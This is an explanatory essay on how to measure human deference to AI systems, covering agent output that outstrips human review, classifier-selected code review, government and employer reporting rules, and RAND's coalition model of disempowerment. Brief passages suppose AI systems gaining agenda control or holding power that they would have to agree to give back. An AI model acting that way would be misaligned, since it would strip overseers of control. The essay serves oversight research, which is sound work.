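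The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI. The most valuable tended to need the most reorganisation, including new roles and rebuilt approval processes, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the study. Tools that fitted into existing routines, such as help with presentations, mostly brought little benefit. One operations director said that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done. In such a company, buying a licence for every employee could multiply the usage count without changing who approves what.

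The obstacle people mentioned most often was that AI produced too much for them to check. AI Founders reproduces counts of mentions, which do not show what share of companies reported this problem.

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

A backlog of unchecked work is a sign that people still see checking as their job, because an office that had stopped reading AI output would have no backlog. In about 5% of the uses, checking took up the time AI had saved. But a backlog also gives managers a reason to drop a check, and the interviews cannot show how many companies had already dropped one and therefore saw no obstacle.

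Employees could sometimes veto automation in practice, although no rule gave them that power. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article about the study, reports that some companies shelved working automation because staff objected, and that a law firm went back to its old process. Other employees kept control of their time by not revealing how many hours AI saved them. One executive found that staff did this because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs.

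That story comes from 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article that also describes authority moving the other way. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question employees about drops in efficiency as they happened. The model of Bloom and colleagues would predict this, because easier reporting helps managers higher up make decisions. The employees lose discretion to their managers without the AI system having to decide anything.

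Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and only two had abolished posts and laid off the people in them. Contractors whose work ends are not counted among the layoffs, but they lose any say in how that work is done. Some, such as those who answered customers from a script, may have decided very little before.

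Hiring fewer people could also affect who can overrule AI later. Models can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write. One law firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers review the AI drafts together, so that the juniors would still develop judgement. If other firms hire fewer juniors instead, they may have fewer people in ten years who can tell when a draft is wrong.

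### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic also studied its own employees, who use agents far more than most people do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This is a usage count, so it does not show whether the agents were carrying out employees' plans or choosing what to build.

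Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A person could redirect or stop the agent at each pause, but the waiting time does not show whether anyone did so. An agent that waits 40 minutes while its user is at lunch adds 40 minutes to the total, even if the user then only replies "continue".

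The study's estimate of reading time is more informative about review. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department. The last column below shows how much a person could read in ten hours a week.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
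|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

Engineers could not read all of it in a week, even if they spent all 168 hours reading. For non-technical staff as a whole, reading it all would take half the working week.

These hours are a poor estimate of how much goes unreviewed. Much of what an agent writes is working material, such as test results and abandoned drafts, and a lawyer may need to read only the finished contract. On the other hand, 250 words a minute is a reading speed, and finding a flaw in a contract or a program takes longer. Even so, if a company with this much output says that people review it, they must be reviewing only a selection.

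Whoever or whatever selects the requests that reach a person has agenda control. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial and urgent requests with the same level of concern. Some employees have responded by building an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and others have one agent review another's work. Suppose a sorting agent receives 500 requests and passes on 20. An employee who considers all 20 carefully has a perfect record of review, even though software has settled the other 480. If the employee wrote the sorting rules, they retain some authority over those 480, but only if the agent applies the rules as they meant them.

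Managing agents, which Anthropic calls "meta-work", made up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. This work includes writing specifications for agents and reviewing their performance, so it could represent real control over many small decisions at once, but it could also consist mostly of keeping the agents busy.

A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026, AI took over this writing, and the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Its members stopped choosing individual greetings but gained influence over how a model behaves elsewhere. No one could tell from a record of their working hours whether they had more authority than before.

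Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. After early 2025, junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, on whom the remaining review depends.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) recounts that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents has a reason to emphasise how much they do, and counting their output generously would also increase the reading hours. Anthropic's staff also have unusually many reasons to test their own product, so other companies may never reach these ratios.

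### When software decides who reviews

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's rules for selecting which code changes people must approve. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Every proposed change goes through automated tests, a bug search by Claude and a separate security review. A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the change's author.

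The team keeps formal authority, since it wrote these rules and can rewrite them. But the classifier controls which changes a second person sees. If it labels a dangerous change as routine, no reviewer can object, and the approval records won't show that one might have. The team could test the classifier by disguising a few risky changes as routine ones and counting how many it sends to a person.

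Wang argues that whether a human read the code is an imprecise measure of what could go wrong with it. The team instead tracks how many changes it has to reverse and how many incidents occur. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share reversed fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that less human reading did not make the code much worse, but it is weaker than it looks because the number of mistakes may still have risen. For example, if 50 of 1,000 changes were reversed in June and 60 of 2,000 in September, the share reversed would have fallen by 40% while the number of reversals rose by 20%.

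Reversals also happen only when someone notices a problem. A change that works smoothly but makes the product do something its developers would not have chosen might stay in place. Noticing it requires people who understand the software, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. In the past, each part usually had someone who had written it, though few people ever had a complete picture of software this size.

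At other companies, agents have made human review more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet done so. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review became a bottleneck, so some of the gain in coding speed did not result in finished software.

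This result is evidence against the idea that reviewers routinely approve whatever an agent writes. If they did, using agents would have led to more approvals but not more revisions. The result does not show that reviewers catch the same proportion of mistakes as before, because the agents' changes may contain more mistakes. If reviewers used to find 8 of 10 mistakes and now find 12 of 20, they request more revisions but miss 8 mistakes instead of 2.

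### Who writes code and who steers it

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone could quote the first figure to argue that people were losing control, or the second to argue that they were not.

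The figures are compatible because they count different things. Imagine 100 changes of 50 lines each, or 5,000 lines in all. AI makes 12 of the changes by itself. In the other 88, people give directions and write 500 of the 4,400 lines. AI has written 4,500 lines, or 90% of the code, but 88% of the changes still needed a person.

The 88% figure is more relevant to who decides, but "steer or contribute" covers both a developer who rejects three designs before accepting a fourth and one who types "fix the failing test" and never looks at the result. The remaining 12% might consist of routine updates that a person authorised in advance, or of changes whose purpose an agent chose. DeepMind could separate these cases by reporting how often a person changed what the code was meant to do, and how often a change went through that nobody had asked for.

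Google reported that AI generated 75% of new code across the company and that developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. The increase could have left decisions about the code unchanged, or it could have given each reviewer far less time per line. The figure does not show how often reviewers rejected or rewrote the code.

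### The US government's inventory

US federal agencies must publish lists of how they use AI and, for some uses, report how much a decision depends on it. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, set the current test in memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025). A use of AI is *high-impact* if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who oversee them and give affected people a way to appeal.

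The test is based on reliance, so it is better suited to measuring authority than an adoption rate is. An agency whose staff refused housing support on the basis of an AI-generated list would have a high-impact use to report, but one that used AI only to word letters would not. The European court used a similar standard in the SCHUFA case, which was whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

However, agencies apply the test to themselves, and it is hard to apply without knowing what staff would have decided unaided. An agency's inventory also gives one answer for thousands of cases, although the AI output may have settled some of them and changed nothing in others. M-25-21 helps by listing some purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can document why its own use does not qualify.

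In December 2024, under an earlier memorandum that also used the phrase "principal basis", the government's combined inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. Agencies had marked 227 of them, or about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. A pilot project with three users and a system that sorts every application to a national programme each count as one use, so the share of decisions that depend on AI could be far higher or lower than 13%. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses.

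An inventory can only include what officials know about. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities, for example, could not have listed ChatGPT's part in the grant cancellations, because nobody had told him about it.

### Employers who classify their own tools

New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to say that automated tools play little part in their hiring and promotion decisions. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain tools for these decisions to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if its score or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

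The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. It applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. If an employer decides that its tool does not, it can skip the audit and the notices, and people outside the company may never learn that the tool exists.

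Even an honest employer could misreport how it makes decisions, because a score's official weight can differ greatly from its effect. Suppose a company weights interviews at 60% and an AI score at 40%. One applicant gets 82 in the interview and 30 from the AI, and another gets 80 and 90. Their totals are 61.2 and 84, so the second applicant gets the job, although the interviewers preferred the first. If interviewers give nearly everyone about 80 while AI scores vary widely, the AI score will determine almost the whole ranking, but the company could still report that interviews count for more.

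For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with neither might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell which, so the 18 reports do not show how many employers let software choose whom to hire.

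Official checks of the same companies can produce very different counts, depending on who interprets the rules. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Employers could give a better answer from records that many already have. A company that keeps each applicant's scores can recalculate its ranking without the AI score and count how many of the people it hired would have ranked too low to get the job. This count leaves out applicants whom the tool rejected before an interview, so the company would also need to interview a random sample of them.

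## From single decisions to a claim about society

If caseworkers in one housing office defer to an AI system, that is evidence about one office, but the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about human influence over the economy, culture and the state. To test it, researchers would need to know how common such deference is across the decisions that matter to people, whether it is growing, and whether people could start making those decisions themselves again.

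*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses one number between 0 and 1 for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and a separate number for the estimated probability that they keep meaningful influence or regain it. A deference rate is evidence only about the first number.

### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues concede that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well many social systems serve people. They propose a list of indicators anyway, and existing statistics cover some of them much better than others.

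| Proposed indicator | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, in national accounts |
| AI's share of GDP | No, national accounts have no separate category for it |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | No, but UK financial regulators ask firms how autonomous their AI is |
| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | In part, for some payments between programs, but without recording supervision |
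| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centric industries | In part, but there is no standard list of AI-heavy industries |
| Share of widely consumed content created primarily by AI | Only estimates from samples, because authors often don't disclose AI use |
| Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | Surveys cover prevalence better than depth |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws |
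| Role of AI in law, policy and security agencies | In part, but the US inventory omits individual defence and intelligence uses |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Indirectly, by comparing opinion polls with later policy |

Labour's share of GDP has the longest record. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share to fall towards zero if AI takes over most work, possibly while people grow richer from company shares or government payments. They call this *relative disempowerment*, because people would keep their purchasing power but lose their influence in the economy. A steep fall would support the hypothesis's claim about bargaining power, but it would not show who makes decisions. The share can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

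More economic statistics would not fill that gap. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the spread of AI agents and robots, and that researchers should read several together, including AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations and the electricity that data centres use. Together, these would measure more fully how much AI an economy has, but none of them shows who makes decisions.

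Authorship is easier to trace in software than in most other content, because programmers' records often show which tools they used. Stein (2026) studied public programs that give AI agents access to tools such as calendars, browsers and payment accounts in *How are AI agents used?*. The share of new programs with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This measure still falls short of the proposed indicator, because "assistance" covers both programs that an agent wrote alone and programs where it corrected a few lines.

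### Corporate decisions and AI spending

The closest official figures on corporate decisions come from a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports the results of the 2024 round, in which 118 firms described their uses of AI. Of these uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of the uses as highly material, for instance because they affected many customers or the firm's finances.

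Like the US government's inventory, the survey counts uses of AI, not decisions. It also reports autonomy and materiality separately, so it does not show how many, if any, of the fully autonomous uses are highly material.

The Bank of England published a new round of its survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) points out that firms use AI widely but rarely let it trade by itself. Of the firms surveyed, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report.

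The 80% figure does not show that software now runs British finance. The two surveys also don't show that autonomy stayed at 2%, because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and their answers were self-reported. Some may not know how much their AI systems decide, since only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

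A broader UK government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers the proportion of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what firms spend on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose a different indicator, which is how much AI systems themselves spend. A company might pay $1 million for an AI system that cannot make any purchases.

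Two sources give partial figures on spending by AI. As part of a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein found that the number of public programs that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is an early sign of what agents could do, but it counts available tools, and even a download doesn't show that an agent used one.

Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402, a system for payments between programs, handled 109.6 million payments totaling about $15 million from May 2025 to 21 April 2026. That averages about 14 cents per payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The figures leave out agents that book flights or reorder stock with an ordinary bank card, whose payments may be much larger.

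Neither source shows whether anyone supervised the spending, and the answer depends on what counts as supervision. If 1,000 shopkeepers each let an agent spend up to $200 a month on stock without approving each order, and every agent spends the full amount, the total is $200,000 a month. None of that is unsupervised if setting a limit counts as supervision, but all of it is if supervision means that a person approves each order.

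### Which groups can settle a choice

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

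Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. In their model, humans can lose power if fewer of them take part in decisions, if AI systems gain a say of their own, or if AI gains control of the agenda.

The metrics can detect a change that voting records would not show. Three officials, A, B and C, approve or refuse grant applications by majority vote. Their agency then introduces an AI screen, and the officials can vote only on the applications it passes.

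| | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions that can approve | A and B; A and C; B and C | The same pairs, each with the AI |
| Size of each | 2 | 3 |
| Human members of each | 2 | 2 |
| Minimal coalitions that can block | Any two officials | Any two officials, or the AI alone |

Each official still has one vote, and an application still needs two officials' votes. But it must now also pass the AI's screen, so the AI can block any application by itself. By Banzhaf's measure, each official also has less voting power. Before the screen, each official could change the result in two of the four possible combinations of the other officials' votes. With the screen, each official can do so in only two of eight possible combinations of the others' votes, while the AI can do so in four of eight.

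A small change to the rules would undo this. If any two officials could recall and approve an application that the screen had rejected, two officials would again be enough for approval, and the AI would drop out of the minimal coalitions. This would work in practice only if the officials knew which applications the screen had rejected and had time to read them.

### Testing the model

Coalitions show who can settle a choice, but not necessarily who changes the results. If the screen passes all 1,000 applications in a year, it belongs to every approving coalition but has changed no results. If it rejects 600, including 200 that the officials would have approved, it has changed 200 results.

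Conversely, three officials who always vote as an AI adviser recommends still form all-human coalitions on paper. Moon and Boudreaux allow for AI systems that effectively join the group that decides, but someone has to judge when advice amounts to membership. Applying their model to advice therefore requires a deference rate or a similar measure.

The number of members in a coalition can also be unclear. On a board of two people and three AI systems, any three members can form a majority. If the three systems run on the same model and always agree, the minimal coalition of AI systems formally has three members, but a single model determines the result of every vote.

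Similar AI systems used by different organisations can cause problems on a larger scale. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen to markets when many AI agents respond to similar information. The committee warned that autonomous AI could make markets more volatile and put more pressure on liquidity, the ease with which firms can raise cash.

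Suppose 100 investment funds each use an AI system that sells heavily on 1% of days. If the systems act independently, about one fund sells heavily on a typical day, and ten or more almost never do so together. If all 100 use the same model and data, they all sell heavily on the same 1% of days and none do on the rest. Each fund's records could be identical in both cases, including how often its managers deferred to the AI. The effect on society can therefore be much larger than an average of single decisions would suggest. Stein describes structural risks of this kind as mostly theoretical so far.

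Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Power is concentrated in this state, but its holder could be a human dictator or a group of people who had to agree unanimously on everything. Whether humans as a whole have lost power to AI depends on who belongs to the coalition, which is why the third metric matters most for the hypothesis.

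In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to decide for themselves, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. An office can test the second and third reasons now by switching its system off for a week. Two offices can have identical coalitions even though only one still employs people who could do the work. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

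Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks AI handles. Time is the easiest of these to interpret, because an officer who once had 40 minutes for a 30-page file and now has four minutes cannot be reading all of it.

### Sampling decisions instead of interactions

Researchers could address several of these gaps by drawing a random sample of decisions and recording how people and software reached each one. The sample should cover everyone affected, such as everyone who applied to a housing office for support in a given month, whether or not an official or an AI system looked at their application. A sample drawn from AI logs would leave out decisions that people made without AI, and a sample of officials' decisions would leave out applicants rejected at an earlier screening stage.

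| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who framed the options | Software set aside 60 of 100 applications, and the caseworker saw the other 40 |
| The AI's output | "Refuse", with the version of the model |
| The person's prior judgement, in a random subset of cases | The caseworker entered "grant" before seeing the output |
| The outcome | The office refused support |
| The stakes | The applicant lost $6,000 in rent support |
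| Any reversal | A tribunal restored the support five months later |

With the prior judgement, researchers can calculate a deference rate. Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas in his own work before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Researchers would ask for a prior judgement in only a random sample of cases, because being asked may change what people do. They would also return some of the 60 discarded applications to a caseworker, without marking them as rejected, to see how many the caseworker would have granted.

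Recording the model's version matters because a supplier may update the system several times during a study. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about randomised studies of people using AI. The solutions they document include version-tracking evaluation tools and shared libraries of standard tasks.

Reversals need a longer follow-up than the other items. If researchers stopped after three months, they would miss the tribunal's ruling in the example and record the refusal as final. They should also note who reversed a decision and why, since a reversal by a human tribunal on appeal is evidence of human control, while an automatic correction by the same software is not.

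### What the sample would cost

The standard formula for the number of observations needed to estimate a proportion is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the expected proportion, *m* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a deference rate near 50% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is about 385. These must all be cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. If people disagree with the AI in 10% of cases, researchers need prior judgements on about 3,850 decisions.

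| Aim | Disagreements | Decisions, if 10% are disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| One deference rate within 10 points | 97 | 970 |
| One deference rate within 5 points | 385 | 3,850 |
| The change between two years within 5 points | 769 each year | 7,690 each year |
| One rate within 5 points, if each caseworker decides in a consistent way | About 1,120 | About 11,200 |

Measuring a trend requires a larger sample because both years' estimates contain errors. Twenty decisions by one caseworker are less informative than 20 decisions by different people, so the last row assumes 20 disagreements per caseworker and a correlation of 0.1 between them, which multiplies the required sample by 2.9.

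If each prior judgement took 20 minutes, 3,850 of them would take almost 1,300 hours. They would add much less time in an office where caseworkers already read every file before consulting the AI. Elsewhere, the added time would roughly equal what caseworkers used to spend on that reading.

Researchers could avoid asking for prior judgements by withholding the AI's output in a random half of cases. With the same rates as before, agreement with the AI would be 90% without the output and 95% with it, and a small error in either percentage would greatly change the estimated deference rate. For a margin of error of five points, this design would need about 21,500 decisions, more than five times as many as asking for prior judgements.

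The number of prior judgements needed also rises as AI improves. If people came to disagree with a system in only 2% of cases, estimating the deference rate to the same precision would take 19,250 judgements. The AI could then change at most two decisions in 100, so a rougher estimate would do for routine matters. For evictions or prison sentences, the more precise estimate may still be worth making.

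A claim about society requires many such samples. Studying 50 kinds of decision, from bail to mortgages, with 3,850 decisions of each kind would take 192,500 prior judgements. Researchers could save money by sampling consequential decisions more heavily and giving the others more weight in the total, and by accepting wider margins of error for each kind. The total would still depend on how much importance they give an eviction relative to a missed appointment, so they should publish results under several sets of importance weights.

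### Privacy, observation and gaming

These records would be more sensitive than usage counts because they would link an applicant's circumstances to an official's private opinion. A manager could also use them to see who disagrees with the software most often, and staff who feared this would enter what they expected the AI to recommend. An independent body, such as a statistical office, could hold the records and publish only totals for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. But small offices might then disappear from the published results, even if one of them handles every asylum claim in a region.

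People may also decide more carefully when they know someone is recording their judgement. Comparing the random subset, where staff give a prior judgement, with the other cases can test this. Suppose staff in the subset initially disagree with the AI in 10% of cases, but their final decisions match its output in 92% of all the subset's cases, which gives a deference rate of 20%. If final decisions match in 95% of the other cases, the deference rate there is about 50%, and recording the judgement has made staff less deferential. The 50% estimate assumes that asking for a judgement doesn't change what staff initially think, which may be wrong if they usually skim files.

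Some staff would look at the AI's output first and then enter a matching "prior" judgement. Software can hide the output until the person has committed to an answer, but it can't stop them from pasting the file into a chatbot on their phone. Planted errors would also help detect this, since a caseworker whose prior judgements repeat those errors has probably seen the AI's answers.

Organisations could game the measure by redefining what counts as a decision. A company that uses software to reject 390 of 400 job applicants could call this "sorting" and report only the ten interviews as decisions. Sampling from all 400 applicants would expose this, if the company keeps records of everyone who applied.

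Targets for human participation can also be gamed. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in high-stakes areas such as military operations. In the grants example, the agency could add a clerk who must sign every approval but cannot refuse any. Humans would then make up three-quarters of each minimal coalition instead of two-thirds, but the screen would block exactly the same applications. A requirement that reviewers stop a certain share of planted errors would be harder to game.

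### No agreed baseline

Even if researchers solved all the practical problems, they would still need to know how much influence humans had before AI to say that humans have lost any, and nobody measured it. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies and governments serve people fairly well. But a tenant whose caseworker followed a rulebook in 1995 may have had no more influence than one whose caseworker follows an AI system today.

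This rules out some claims, such as that humans have lost 30% of their influence since 2020, but researchers can still measure change from now on. A study that began in 2027 and used the same method every year could show whether deference had risen by 2032, even if nobody agreed on what the level ought to be. Researchers could also use offices that have not yet adopted AI as a comparison, as long as they study them before they adopt it.

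Human advice can also serve as a baseline. If two caseworkers who read the same file disagree 20% of the time, a tenant's result already depends on which of them gets the file. Researchers could show caseworkers a recommendation from a colleague in some cases and from an AI in others, without saying which, and compare how often they defer to each. If caseworkers gave way in half of their disagreements with either adviser, the deference would not be specific to AI. The scale would still differ, because one AI system, unlike a colleague, can advise every caseworker in the country.

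### Delegation that people endorse

People hand over decisions all the time without feeling that they have lost anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this. In its account, meaningful agency requires that people have a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, but they don't have to supervise every action. Even Boudreaux says that AI has increased his own agency in many ways, by letting him write apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

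People can have as much influence as they want even when the deference rate is high. Researchers could survey people about whether they endorse a delegation and whether they could end it, but the results would depend on whom the researchers asked. The housing director who installed the system may be happy with it, while the applicants, who never agreed to it, may not know it exists.

Endorsement by each person may also fail to protect people collectively. Boudreaux argues that "thousands or millions" of reasonable delegations can add up to a situation where no human is really deciding. This follows if one person's delegation makes it harder for others to reverse theirs. A bank can go back to human loan officers only while there are enough trained officers to hire, and if every bank stops training them, none can go back quickly. Large numbers alone are not enough, because a million people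 who can each take back what they delegated next week have lost little. Researchers could track how hard it is to go back by counting how many people in a profession still do the work without AI and measuring how long it takes to train a new one.

### Resistance and missing mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the hypothesis itself. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, do not specify the social mechanisms that would produce them. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Yet people organise, strike, change laws and abandon technologies. They also react to what they expect. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails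 even if it was sound.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition between firms and dependence on state payments to weaken it. These are mechanisms, so Jedlička's charge is partly unfair. But the paper doesn't show how strong they are compared with the opposing forces, and Jedlička is right that the forecast depends on their relative strength.

Jedlička's list includes some effects that point towards disempowerment, such as attachment to AI systems and lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo, as well as counter-mobilisation and *reactance*, people's tendency to push back when they feel that something threatens their freedom. The critique therefore widens the range of possible futures more than it makes the hypothesis improbable.

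Publishing a measure of AI decision-making can also change later results. If a government announced that AI had settled 40% of benefit claims, claimants might protest, or officials might decide that resistance was pointless and stop checking. Either response would change the next year's figure. A monitoring programme should therefore record strikes, new laws and cancelled systems alongside its deference rates, and should not assume that a rising rate will keep rising.

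Researchers could test the disagreement over competition directly by following pairs of similar firms in which one keeps human review of its AI system's decisions and the other drops it. If the firms that keep review steadily lose customers or adopt their rivals' practices, that would support the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues rely on most. If they keep both their customers and their review, perhaps because customers trust them more or because their rivals make costly mistakes, the pressure to give up oversight is weaker than the hypothesis implies. The paired firms would have to be otherwise alike, since a company that can afford careful review may also be more profitable for unrelated reasons.
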